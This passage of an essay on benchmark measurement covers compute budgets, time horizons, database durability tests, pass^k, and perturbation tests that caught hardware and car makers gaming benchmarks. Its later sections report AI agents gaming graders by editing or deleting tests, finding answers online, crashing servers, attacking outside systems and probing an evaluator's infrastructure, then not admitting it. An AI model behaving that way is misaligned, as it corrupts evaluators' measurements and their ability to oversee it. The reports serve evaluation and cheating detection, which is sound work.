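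The ARC benchmarks also show uneven returns. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the first version, raising o3's effort from low to medium roughly doubled its cost per task, from $1.22 to $2.52, but raised its score only from 1.9 to 2.9 percent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects each model's results at different effort levels with a line, and says these lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases.

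The scaffold can determine when more effort stops improving a model's score. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at every effort level, so more effort could barely raise its score.

### Budgets and time horizons

A budget limit can also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. Many of these estimates use the *time horizon*, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. An 80 percent time horizon requires greater reliability and is therefore shorter.

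AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the tasks that determine a strong model's horizon. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80 percent horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

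Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend also became steeper. In February 2026 AISI estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the horizon on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a trend 60 percent steeper would double it about every 2.9 months. Quoting a doubling time without the token budget leaves out a factor that can change it by that much.

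METR's tasks are mostly in software, and the horizons it measures have also grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave o3 a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 publicly available models had reached horizons of as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and it estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The new tasks have checkable answers, and extra compute tends to help most on tasks of that kind. The same agents might have shorter horizons on work where they can't tell whether they have made a mistake.

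### Failed attempts in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that there were 372 groups of results. Each group either solved an open problem or made substantial progress on one, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Almost all came from one AI agent and a single prompt.

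These results are extraordinary, and the failures don't make any of the proofs less valid. But the failures matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether the model could help with a particular problem. The success rate was about 9.3 percent, counting partial progress as success. That rate is only a rough guide, because the mathematician's problem may be easier or harder than the ones OpenAI chose.

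Failed attempts also add to the compute needed per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If the model used that much on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per result. The true figure could be higher or lower, since failed attempts may have run longer or stopped early. But 32 hours is probably a better estimate than three of the compute a mathematician should expect to use for each success.

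If the checker were imperfect, the number of failures would also affect how far readers could trust the successes. If human reviewers mistakenly accepted 1 percent of the roughly 3,630 failed proofs, they would accept around 36, and nearly a tenth of the apparent successes would be wrong. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs, which largely removes this risk for those results.

OpenAI also published statistics on the problems it had attempted. After an earlier release of ten solutions, people had to guess how many problems it had tried. In September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed rumour on a social network for mathematicians that OpenAI had tried about 500, which would mean a success rate of 2 percent. Comparing that rate with the October figures doesn't show whether the model improved, because the rumoured number may be wrong and the later problems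 may have been easier.

A single prompt can account for many attempts, because a researcher can send it repeatedly and keep the best answer. A record of attempts should therefore include the number of runs per problem as well as the number of problems.

### Choosing what to report

An evaluator can report the score at a fixed budget, a curve of score against cost, the cost per success, or the highest score at any cost. An invented comparison of two systems shows how the choice can change the winner:

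| Limit per task | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | 55% | 75% |

With a fixed budget, X wins at $1, the systems tie at $10, and Y wins at $100. A fixed budget is simple and keeps the richest entrant from winning by outspending the others. It suits a customer who already knows how much they will spend. But the organizer's choice of limit can decide the ranking, and a low limit understates what a system can do.

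If every run uses its whole budget, X's lowest cost per success is $2.50 and Y's is $5, both at the $1 limit. A business with plenty of similar tasks and a good checker might choose X on that basis. But the figure doesn't show that X fails on 60 percent of the tasks at that limit. A system that solves only the easiest tasks can have a low cost per success, and the figure is undefined for a system that solves none.

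Y ranks first on the highest score at any cost, with 75 percent. This measure suits questions about what is possible, such as whether any system can prove a certain theorem or break into a certain network. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. A regulator who saw only the 5 percent figure could badly underestimate the danger. The evaluator should still report the cost and the number of attempts, because a criminal with $1,000 can afford far less compute than a government with $10 million.

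The cost curve is the most informative of the four, since readers can find the score at their own budget and see whether scores were still rising at the highest budget tested. It need not cost much more to produce than a single score at that highest budget. An evaluator can run every task with a high limit, record the cost at which each run succeeded, and calculate the scores for lower limits from those records. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit, but an agent told it has only $1 may skip planning that it would do with $100.

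Even a curve of scores against compute can stop at too small a budget. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude GPT-6 Astra's highest-effort runs with either harness. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

### Equal budgets for people and models

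Comparing AI systems with people also requires deciding what to make equal. A time limit favors systems that can work in parallel. When o3 made 1,024 attempts at each ARC task instead of six, it used about 172 times as much compute but took less than 11 times as long, with the time per task rising from 1.3 minutes to 13.8.

A low token limit may give a model a much smaller budget than the human expert it competes against. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. The most expensive 50-million-token run in AISI's earlier tests cost less than $60, so $2,000 might pay for more than 30 such runs. This comparison is rough because those tests used different tasks and the price depends on the model.

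People's failed attempts also belong in the comparison. METR takes the human time for a task from the people who completed it. Suppose three of five people finish a task in four hours each, and the other two each give up after six. The average successful time is four hours, but the group spent 24 hours in total, or eight hours per success. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The trend's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

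When people and AI work together, evaluators can hold human time constant and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training program. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This would be useful to an employer with scarce researchers, but equal human time doesn't mean equal total cost. If one model costs more to run, or works for longer while its user is away, part of the speed-up comes from extra computation.

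## Durability, and what may carry over between tasks

Even on an equal budget, one system can look better than another by reporting work as finished before it is safely stored. Database testers guard against this by requiring four properties, called *ACID*. Suppose Ana transfers $100 to Ben, so the database must subtract $100 from her account and add it to his.

- *Atomicity* means that the database makes both changes or neither. If the computer crashes between them, the database cancels the first.
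- *Consistency* means that the transfer leaves the database's rules intact. Here, the two balances must add up to the same total as before.
- *Isolation* means that simultaneous transactions give the same result as if they had run one after another. If Ana's salary arrives during the transfer, neither change overwrites the other.
- *Durability* means that once the database has confirmed the transfer, the transfer survives a failure such as a power cut.

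Durability takes time because the database has to save a record of the transfer to storage that keeps its contents without power, usually a disk. Suppose saving to disk takes 10 milliseconds and updating memory takes a tenth of a millisecond. A program that waits for each reply before sending its next transaction can complete about 100 transactions a second if the database saves before replying, or almost 10,000 if it replies first and saves later. A database can narrow this gap by saving many users' transactions together, but each user still waits for the disk. If a database that replies first saves only once a second, a power cut could erase thousands of transfers that customers think are complete.

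The TPC's rules forbid this shortcut. TPC-C, which succeeded TPC-A, measures how many new orders a wholesale supplier's database can process per minute. Under its specification (TPC, 2010), a transaction counts as committed only when the system has written the changes, or a log of them, to a durable medium. The system can't start replying until then. Memory with a backup power supply can qualify as durable, but the vendor has to include the power supply in the price.

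### The TPC's durability tests

Vendors must show that the system recovers from the loss of a disk, a sudden crash, the loss of memory contents and a complete power failure. For each failure, the test has six steps:

1. Count the orders in the database.
2. Submit new orders for at least five minutes. A separate machine records each confirmed order in a "success" file, which the failure can't erase.
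3. Cause the failure.
4. Restart the system using its normal recovery procedure.
5. Compare the success file with the database, which must contain every confirmed order and no cancelled ones. Then count the orders again. The increase may exceed the number of confirmed orders by at most one per terminal, because the failure may have cut off the reply to an order that the database had just saved.
6. Check that the numbers of the undelivered orders have no gaps.

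In the crash and memory tests, the system must use the full database and run at at least 90 percent of the vendor's reported speed. Vendors may test the loss of a disk on a smaller version of the system.

Silicon Graphics (1994) reported running similar tests for TPC-A on an $11.1 million system that ran Oracle's database at about 2,050 transactions per second. Its engineers copied bad data over parts of two disks, restored a backup, and used the log to replay the transactions made since the backup. They also pulled out one of the two disks that held copies of the log, and the system kept running. In another test, they switched off the main power during a run. After the restart, every transaction in the success file was in the database, and the tellers' balances added up to their branches' balances.

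Oracle's discrete transactions passed the atomicity and isolation tests, as did ordinary ones. A feature can therefore provide the required guarantees and still be of little use outside the benchmark. The ACID tests can also miss faults. They cover only one failure at a time, and the TPC acknowledges that no finite series of tests can prove that a system fully supports ACID.

TPC-C also requires the vendor to configure the system to sustain its reported speed for eight hours without an operator, though the measurement itself may last only two. This prevents a vendor from using a fast disk for the log during the measurement and a slower, shared one afterwards. The vendor doesn't have to run the system for eight hours, but must explain how it verified that the speed was sustainable.

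Many databases save the log immediately but copy changed records from memory to disk later, in a step called a *checkpoint*. A vendor could raise its score by postponing this work until the measurement ended, so TPC-C requires a checkpoint at least every 30 minutes and at least four during the measurement. Frequent checkpoints also limit how much of the log the database has to replay after a crash. Raab explains in *TPC-C* that the ACID requirements test whether a system is ready for production, including whether it can recover efficiently.

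A speed claim holds only if the system kept the required guarantee at that speed. TPC-C requires every mechanism that supports ACID to be on during both the durability test and the speed measurement, so a vendor can't turn off the log to get a faster result. It allows weaker isolation for one transaction, a report on low stock, for which slightly inconsistent data is good enough. The guarantee should fit the work. For example, a website that counts page views may reasonably prefer speed to durability.

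### Work that passes the check but fails in use

The comparison is only an analogy, because AI agents don't offer a guarantee like durability. An agent's message that it has finished, or a pass from an automatic grader, is like the database's confirmation, and work that later proves wrong or unusable is like the lost transfer.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight. The evaluator should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, did this kind of check on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Their grader looks for missing or incorrect changes, and for extra ones, such as an update to another customer's record. In most failures, the agent did not recover from a tool error, and some of those agents carried on as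 if the action had succeeded.

Code is usually checked with automatic tests, but a project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes to accept, are best placed to judge whether a change is usable. In an early study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of attempts at 18 tasks, but none of the 15 changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 faults. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program.) The fixes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each fix. They accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes,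 although the projects had merged all of them.

METR used that 68 percent as its baseline, so if the maintainers accepted a model's changes for 34 percent of the faults, its adjusted score would be 50. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than those from the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't fix the fault.

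Strict reviewing does not fully explain the gap. METR also calculated scores that counted a change as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80 percent of the way to acceptable. About 85 percent of the human repairs met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their scores on the automatic tests.

The comparison with people is less fair, because the human repairs had usually been through rounds of feedback, while each model had one attempt and no chance to revise. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. All five models are now more than a year old, so newer models may have a different rate. But the study shows that a change could pass SWE-bench's tests and still be unusable. If half of the passing changes are unusable, each usable change costs twice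 as much as each pass, before counting the cost of review.

A maintainer's acceptance of a change is only a check, and problems that appear later are closer to a failure of durability. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10 percent of human changes needed a fix, about 15 percent of the agents' changes would. The agent that made the change also supplied about 70 percent of the fixes. Agents may have worked on different kinds of changes from people, which could explain some of the difference in odds.

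*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make a program faster. Eighteen succeeded, while nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests couldn't have shown that the change worked. The sample is small, but the mistake is basic, because confirming a speedup requires timing the program before and after the change.

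The analogy fails in two ways. After a crash, a confirmed order is either in the database or missing, but maintainers can reasonably disagree about whether code is acceptable, as they did about almost a third of the human repairs. Also, a database that skips durability is faster because it leaves out a known step, whereas an agent may work just as long on a bad change as on a good one. An evaluator can't turn a durability guarantee back on and measure the agent again, and so has to check more of the work or report the score only as a rate of passing tests.

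### The chance that every run succeeds

A database has to process every order correctly, but an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time on the same task. *Pass^k* is the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed, in contrast to pass@k, which needs only one success. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*:

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

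Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024, and *WRIT* (2026) gives the usual estimate. If *s* of *n* runs of a task succeed, the estimate for that task is C(s, k)/C(n, k), and evaluators average these estimates over tasks, as they do for pass@k. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21 percent.

Raising a benchmark's average score to the power of *k* can give a badly wrong answer. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, ran each model eight times on every task:

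| | Success on one run | Success on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

If Opus 5.5 had a 69 percent chance on every task, it would succeed on all eight runs only about 5 percent of the time. The actual figure is 44 percent because the model nearly always solves some tasks and rarely solves others. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average, but Gemini's successes are concentrated in tasks it solves every time.

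A customer can still see many failures from a model with a high pass^k. If a customer gives Opus 5.5 eight different tasks chosen at random from this benchmark, it has only about a 5 percent chance of solving them all. Consistency does let the customer learn which tasks to trust the model with.

Other recent results show similar gaps. Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 percent of individual runs and completed 47.5 percent of the tasks on all 20. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, solved 89 percent of the tasks at least once but only 11 percent every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that only 12 of the 24 tasks solved at least once in five runs were solved every time.

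The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming in unfamiliar projects, GPT-6 Astra got full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once on 47 tasks, and Astra on 36. Opus 5.5 also got full marks on slightly more of its individual runs, 26.6 percent against 23.4. For new tasks, this casts doubt on the suggestion in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* that Astra would suit a user who needs a single attempt to be right. Astra is the better choice for repeating a task it has already done well.

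Repeated runs also make average scores more reliable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run they used. A reported gain of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

### What a system may remember

Repeated runs are useful only if the earlier ones don't help the later ones. SPEC runs each of its programs two or three times on the same input to show that the result is repeatable. Many computers adapt to a program while it runs, for instance by rearranging its instructions. If a computer kept these adaptations between runs, it could finish faster each time. SPEC warns that in the extreme case it could recognize the program and its input and simply print the answer.

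SPEC still considers such adaptation useful and allows it even in base scores, as long as nothing learned about a specific program carries over to a later run. A computer may replace slow instructions with faster ones during a run, but it may not reuse those replacements on the next run, even if they stayed in memory by accident. It also may not keep a record that an optimization failed. But it may keep general adjustments, such as setting aside more of a certain kind of memory because all of today's programs have needed it.

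The resources used for adaptation count as part of the system. If a tester reserves four of a computer's 64 cores for the optimizing software, SPEC still requires the tester to report the system as a 64-core computer.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of the forbidden information could be a file of notes, a stored answer, a change made to the model's parameters during the test, or something the evaluator forgot to delete. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Leftover data can also lower scores, for instance by filling the disk so that several runs fail for the same reason. Anthropic therefore recommends starting each attempt in a clean environment, and Li and colleagues reset the database and tools before every run.

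Many AI companies store the results of processing a long prompt so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. This makes the next request cheaper but gives the model no new information, so an evaluator who measures only accuracy can leave this caching on. In a test of cost or speed, however, a cache filled by an earlier run would make the system look cheaper or faster than it would be for a new customer.

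A good argument against wiping an agent's memory after every task is that, if customers get an agent with memory, a test without it will understate the agent's value. For example, a company that uses an agent for months wants it to remember that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. Anthropic says that the agent in a test should work roughly like the one customers use.

An evaluator can allow this kind of learning without letting the agent practise on the test's answers. The agent starts with an empty memory and works through a series of different tasks, keeping its notes throughout. It receives corrections only if a real user would provide them. The evaluator then erases the memory and repeats the series in another order, because the agent may learn more from some orders than from others. To measure how much the memory contributed, the evaluator also runs the test with the memory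 erased after every task and compares the results.

Suppose an agent with a memory solves 50 percent of the first 20 tasks in such a series and 75 percent of the last 20, while the version without a memory solves 50 percent throughout. A customer with a single task can expect a 50 percent success rate, and one who keeps the agent for months can expect about 75 percent. The average over the whole series predicts neither customer's success rate, and it would rise if the evaluator added more tasks at the end. The evaluator should therefore report how the success rate changed over the series, as well as the resources used to keep and read the notes.

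SPEC's distinction between specific and general information is harder to apply to agents. Suppose an agent fixes a fault in an accounting program and notes that the program stores all dates in London time. SPEC's rule would forbid a computer to keep a fact about one program, but any employer would expect a programmer to remember it. The note may help the agent fix other faults in the same program but be useless in other programs. An evaluator who wants to know how well the agent would do at a new company should end the series with tasks from a program it has never worked on.

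## Tests that catch hidden work and benchmark gaming

SPEC can forbid a computer from carrying stored answers from one run to the next, but the rule is hard to enforce unless someone can detect violations. Vendors rarely let outsiders read their software, and most AI developers keep their training data private. A *perturbation test* can reveal some hidden work without that access. The tester changes something that should not affect a legitimate result, runs the benchmark again and checks whether the score is different.

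In the benchmark that sorts one particular list of a million names, the tester replaces the list with a million other names of similar length. An ordinary sorting routine takes about as long as before. Software that stored the old sorted list either prints the wrong answer or has to sort the new names.

Few changes leave an honest score exactly the same, so the tester also needs a comparison system that has had no chance to prepare for the original test. If the suspect's score falls from *s* to *s′* and the comparison's from *c* to *c′*, then:

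excess drop = (s − s′) − (c − c′)

Suppose the suspect system's score falls from 80 to 65 and the comparison system's score falls from 60 to 52. The change probably made the test about 8 points harder, which leaves 7 points of the suspect system's drop unexplained.

### Renamed games and a free camera

In 2001 many reviewers judged graphics cards by how many images per second they could draw in the game Quake III. The website HardOCP changed every "Quake" in the program to "Quack" and ran it again on a computer with ATI's Radeon 8500 card. Slashdot's *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?* reports that the renamed game ran about 15 percent slower with the same driver, the software that controls the card. ATI's driver drew surfaces in less detail when it detected the game's name, so the renamed game also looked better.

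The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) defended ATI, arguing that many players already chose lower detail for speed and that nobody would notice the difference without enlarging the picture to four times its size. People who bought the card to play Quake III did get a faster game, but reviewers also used Quake III to judge how the card would run other games, which the tweaks didn't speed up. ATI soon changed the driver. Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, found that the ATI card's images now matched those of Nvidia's rival card and that their speeds differed by less than 4 percent.

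In 2003, testers caught Nvidia gaming a graphics benchmark called 3DMark03. Its scenes follow a fixed camera path, but a version for developers let testers steer the camera themselves. When they looked away from the usual path, the sky ended abruptly. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003), from the company that made the benchmark, explains that Nvidia's driver recognized the scene and left out the sky just beyond the standard view. This was a form of precomputation, because Nvidia's engineers knew the camera's path and could work out in advance what nobody would see.

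Futuremark found eight such mechanisms. It then made trivial changes to the benchmark's code, such as swapping two of the chip's temporary storage slots, which changed neither the images nor the amount of work. The score of one Nvidia card fell from 5,806 to 4,679, a drop of 19.4 percent. Futuremark reported the drop as 24.1 percent because it divided by the lower score instead of the original one.

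The score of an ATI card, used for comparison, fell by 1.9 percent, within Futuremark's 3 percent margin of error. Nvidia's score fell by about 17.5 percentage points more. But almost all of ATI's drop came from one scene, where its result changed by 8.2 percent. Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver had recognized that scene too. Testers should check each part of a score as well as the total, which can hide a large change in one part.

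After talks with Nvidia, Futuremark backed away from the accusation of cheating in a joint statement, as The Register (2003) reported. The measurements stood, and the two companies had argued mainly about what to call them. The altered benchmark soon became less useful, because vendors can adapt to a perturbation once a tester publishes it. When Tom's Hardware tested the same model of card with a later Nvidia driver, the score rose from 4,729 to 5,715 because the optimizations that Futuremark had disabled were working again.

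If renaming a test program changes its score, the software treats that test differently, but the change doesn't show why. TechPowerUp describes a later Radeon driver that recognized FurMark, a stress test for graphics cards, by its file name. Renaming FurMark *raised* the score. The driver had apparently slowed the card down because cards in that series tended to fail the test at full speed.

### Renamed phone benchmarks

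In 2013 reporters at Ars Technica noticed that Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 phone scored far higher on benchmarks than an LG phone with the same processor. According to their article, which MacSurfer reproduces, they took apart the benchmark Geekbench, changed only its internal name, and reassembled it as "Stealthbench". Under the original name, the phone kept all four processor cores running at top speed even when idle. Under the new name, the cores slowed down or switched off as usual. Recognizing a benchmark by name raised the phone's score by about 20 percent on Geekbench and about 50 percent on another benchmark, Linpack. The reporters also found the list of benchmark names in the phone's software.

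Shimpi and Klug (2013), in *They're (Almost) All Dirty*, found similar behavior in eight of the 13 devices in their table. The LG phone was one of the eight, but it did not react to Geekbench, so it was a fair comparison for that test but not for some others.

Their own tests of renamed benchmarks on the Note 3 showed smaller gains, of 3.3 and 10 percent on two versions of a graphics test. The phone had skipped its usual gradual acceleration, which matters most in a benchmark with many short bursts of work, but it hadn't raised its maximum speed. They also measured a 4.4 percent difference on a processor test, but part of it had nothing to do with the name, because they compared two editions of the app and phone makers had tuned only the older one. The Ars Technica test was cleaner because the reporters changed only one thing.

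Geekbench's developers added a detector to the app. *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (Geekbench, 2014) reports that the detector identified ten Samsung and Sony devices from thousands of results, and that Samsung removed the boost in its next Android update. Shimpi and Klug had expected manufacturers to become harder to catch by recognizing a benchmark from the work it does instead of its name. Renaming the benchmark would not expose this, because the renamed copy does the same work.

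### Volkswagen's cars on the road

Laboratories test a car's emissions by running it on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University instead drove three diesel cars on set routes with portable measuring equipment (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, paid for the work. It hoped to show European lawmakers that diesels could run with low nitrogen oxide emissions, according to CAFEE (2019), the university center that did the testing.

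WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, in road tests, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the US standard allowed, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much. Volkswagen had used a *defeat device*, software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Its engineers admitted this to California's regulators in September 2015, more than two years after the road tests.

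A road test changes many more conditions than renaming a file does. Hills, traffic and weather can raise emissions even in a car without a defeat device. Zemo's *On-road NOx emissions exceed Euro 6 limits by 7 times* (2017) reports a later ICCT finding that modern diesels averaged about seven times the European limit on the road. The US and European limits differ, so the multiples aren't directly comparable, but a result of 5 to 20 times the US limit did not by itself prove that a car had a defeat device. Driving the laboratory's pattern of speeds on a test track would have been a narrower test, because it would have changed the setting but not the driving. The road figures still mattered to people breathing the air, whatever the cause of the emissions.

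### MLPerf's four checks

Reviewers routinely use perturbation to check results on MLPerf's inference benchmark, which measures how fast a system can run a trained model. They often can't read the vendors' software because it is secret, but they can change the program MLPerf supplies to send the queries and time the answers. Reddi and colleagues describe four checks.

**Answers logged during speed runs.** MLPerf measures accuracy and speed separately. In the accuracy run, the program sends the whole dataset and records every answer. In the speed run, it normally discards the answers, because recording them could slow the system down. A vendor could exploit this by returning quick nonsense during speed runs. To catch this, the program records a random sample of answers during a speed run, and reviewers compare them with those from the accuracy run. The sample can be small. If 1 percent of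 the answers are nonsense, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95.

**Unique and duplicate queries.** MLPerf prohibits systems from storing answers for reuse, and checks for this by sending a batch of queries that are all different and then a batch with many repeats. Suppose a system takes 10 milliseconds to classify a photograph and a tenth of a millisecond to look up a stored answer. A thousand different photographs take 10 seconds. If the second batch consists of 100 photographs sent ten times each, a system that follows the rule still takes 10 seconds, while one that stores answers takes about 1.1 seconds.

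**Substitute datasets.** The previous check would miss a vendor who had stored answers to the entire public dataset before the test, because both batches would be equally fast. Reviewers can measure speed and accuracy again on a dataset the vendor hasn't prepared for, since answers stored for the old photographs won't help with new ones.

**Alternate random seeds.** MLPerf generates the random-looking order and timing of its queries from a fixed starting number, or *seed*, which produces the same sequence every time. An engineer could tune a system to that sequence, for instance by preparing for a burst of queries 40 seconds into the run. MLPerf forbids this because real users don't arrive on schedule, and reviewers check for it by changing the seed. Even a system without such tuning will vary a little in speed from one sequence to another, so only a larger drop is suspicious.

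In the first round, in 2019, reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 results from the closed division, where every vendor runs an equivalent model. MLPerf released 166 of the results. The issues included missed accuracy targets, slow responses, too few queries and misread rules, so not all of them were cheating. Various automatic checks found many of the issues, leaving a workload that about three engineers could handle. Reddi and colleagues don't say how many the perturbation tests uncovered.

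### Reading an agent's transcript

An AI agent can find a shortcut during the test that neither its developer nor the evaluator anticipated. The evaluator then doesn't know what to perturb, but usually has a *transcript*, the record of the agent's messages and actions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition leaves out intent, so evaluators don't have to decide what a model was trying to do.

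CAISI distinguishes two types of benchmark gaming. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In *grader gaming*, it earns a high automated score without doing the intended task. For example, an agent asked to fix a calculation might delete the check that reports the error.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI used three AI reviewers because there were too many transcripts for people to read. Each reviewer received the transcript, the score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The reviewers rated their confidence in each finding from 1 to 10. CAISI kept the findings with an average confidence rating of at least 5, and people then checked every case in which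 cheating appeared to have succeeded.

| Benchmark | How the agent succeeded | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Got past the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

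These rates are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. They also combine models that behaved differently. CAISI lists five models on SWE-bench Verified, each run once on 498 tasks. All five cases of grader gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so its own rate was 1 percent. Both cases of looking up newer code came from o3.

The last row, which is more serious, gives successful cheating as a share of all transcripts, including failures. If a model solves 20 percent of the tasks on such a benchmark and 4.8 points of that come from crashing servers, nearly a quarter of its successes are false. Several models found the same loopholes, so repairing a few tasks would remove much of the problem.

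Unsuccessful attempts to game the benchmarks were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark restores the original tests before grading.

Perturbation also works on agents if the evaluator knows what kind of shortcut to look for. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding hidden tests that check different values from the ones an agent can see. These tests serve the same purpose as Futuremark's movable camera. Suppose a visible test expects shipping for a 3-kilogram parcel to cost $12. A program that always returns $12 passes that test but fails a hidden one that expects a different cost for a 5-kilogram parcel.

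### Attempts to cheat in AISI's tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes a similar review of newer models, in which an AI monitor read the records of hacking tasks with explicit limits. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, for instance by searching for solutions online or attacking a computer outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so these rates come to about 67 and 37 runs.

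AISI's rates count attempts to cheat, while CAISI's count successful cheating, so the difference between them doesn't show that models now cheat more. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that training methods matter more. Because its staff also review transcripts by hand, AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated its published scores.

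Asking a model whether it cheated could not replace this review. The models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the forbidden action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

AISI once mistakenly set up a task that nobody could solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but evaluators can create another useful test by deliberately including a few impossible tasks in a secure environment. An honest agent must score zero on them, so any pass means that the grader is faulty or the agent took a shortcut.

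### Testing the benchmark itself

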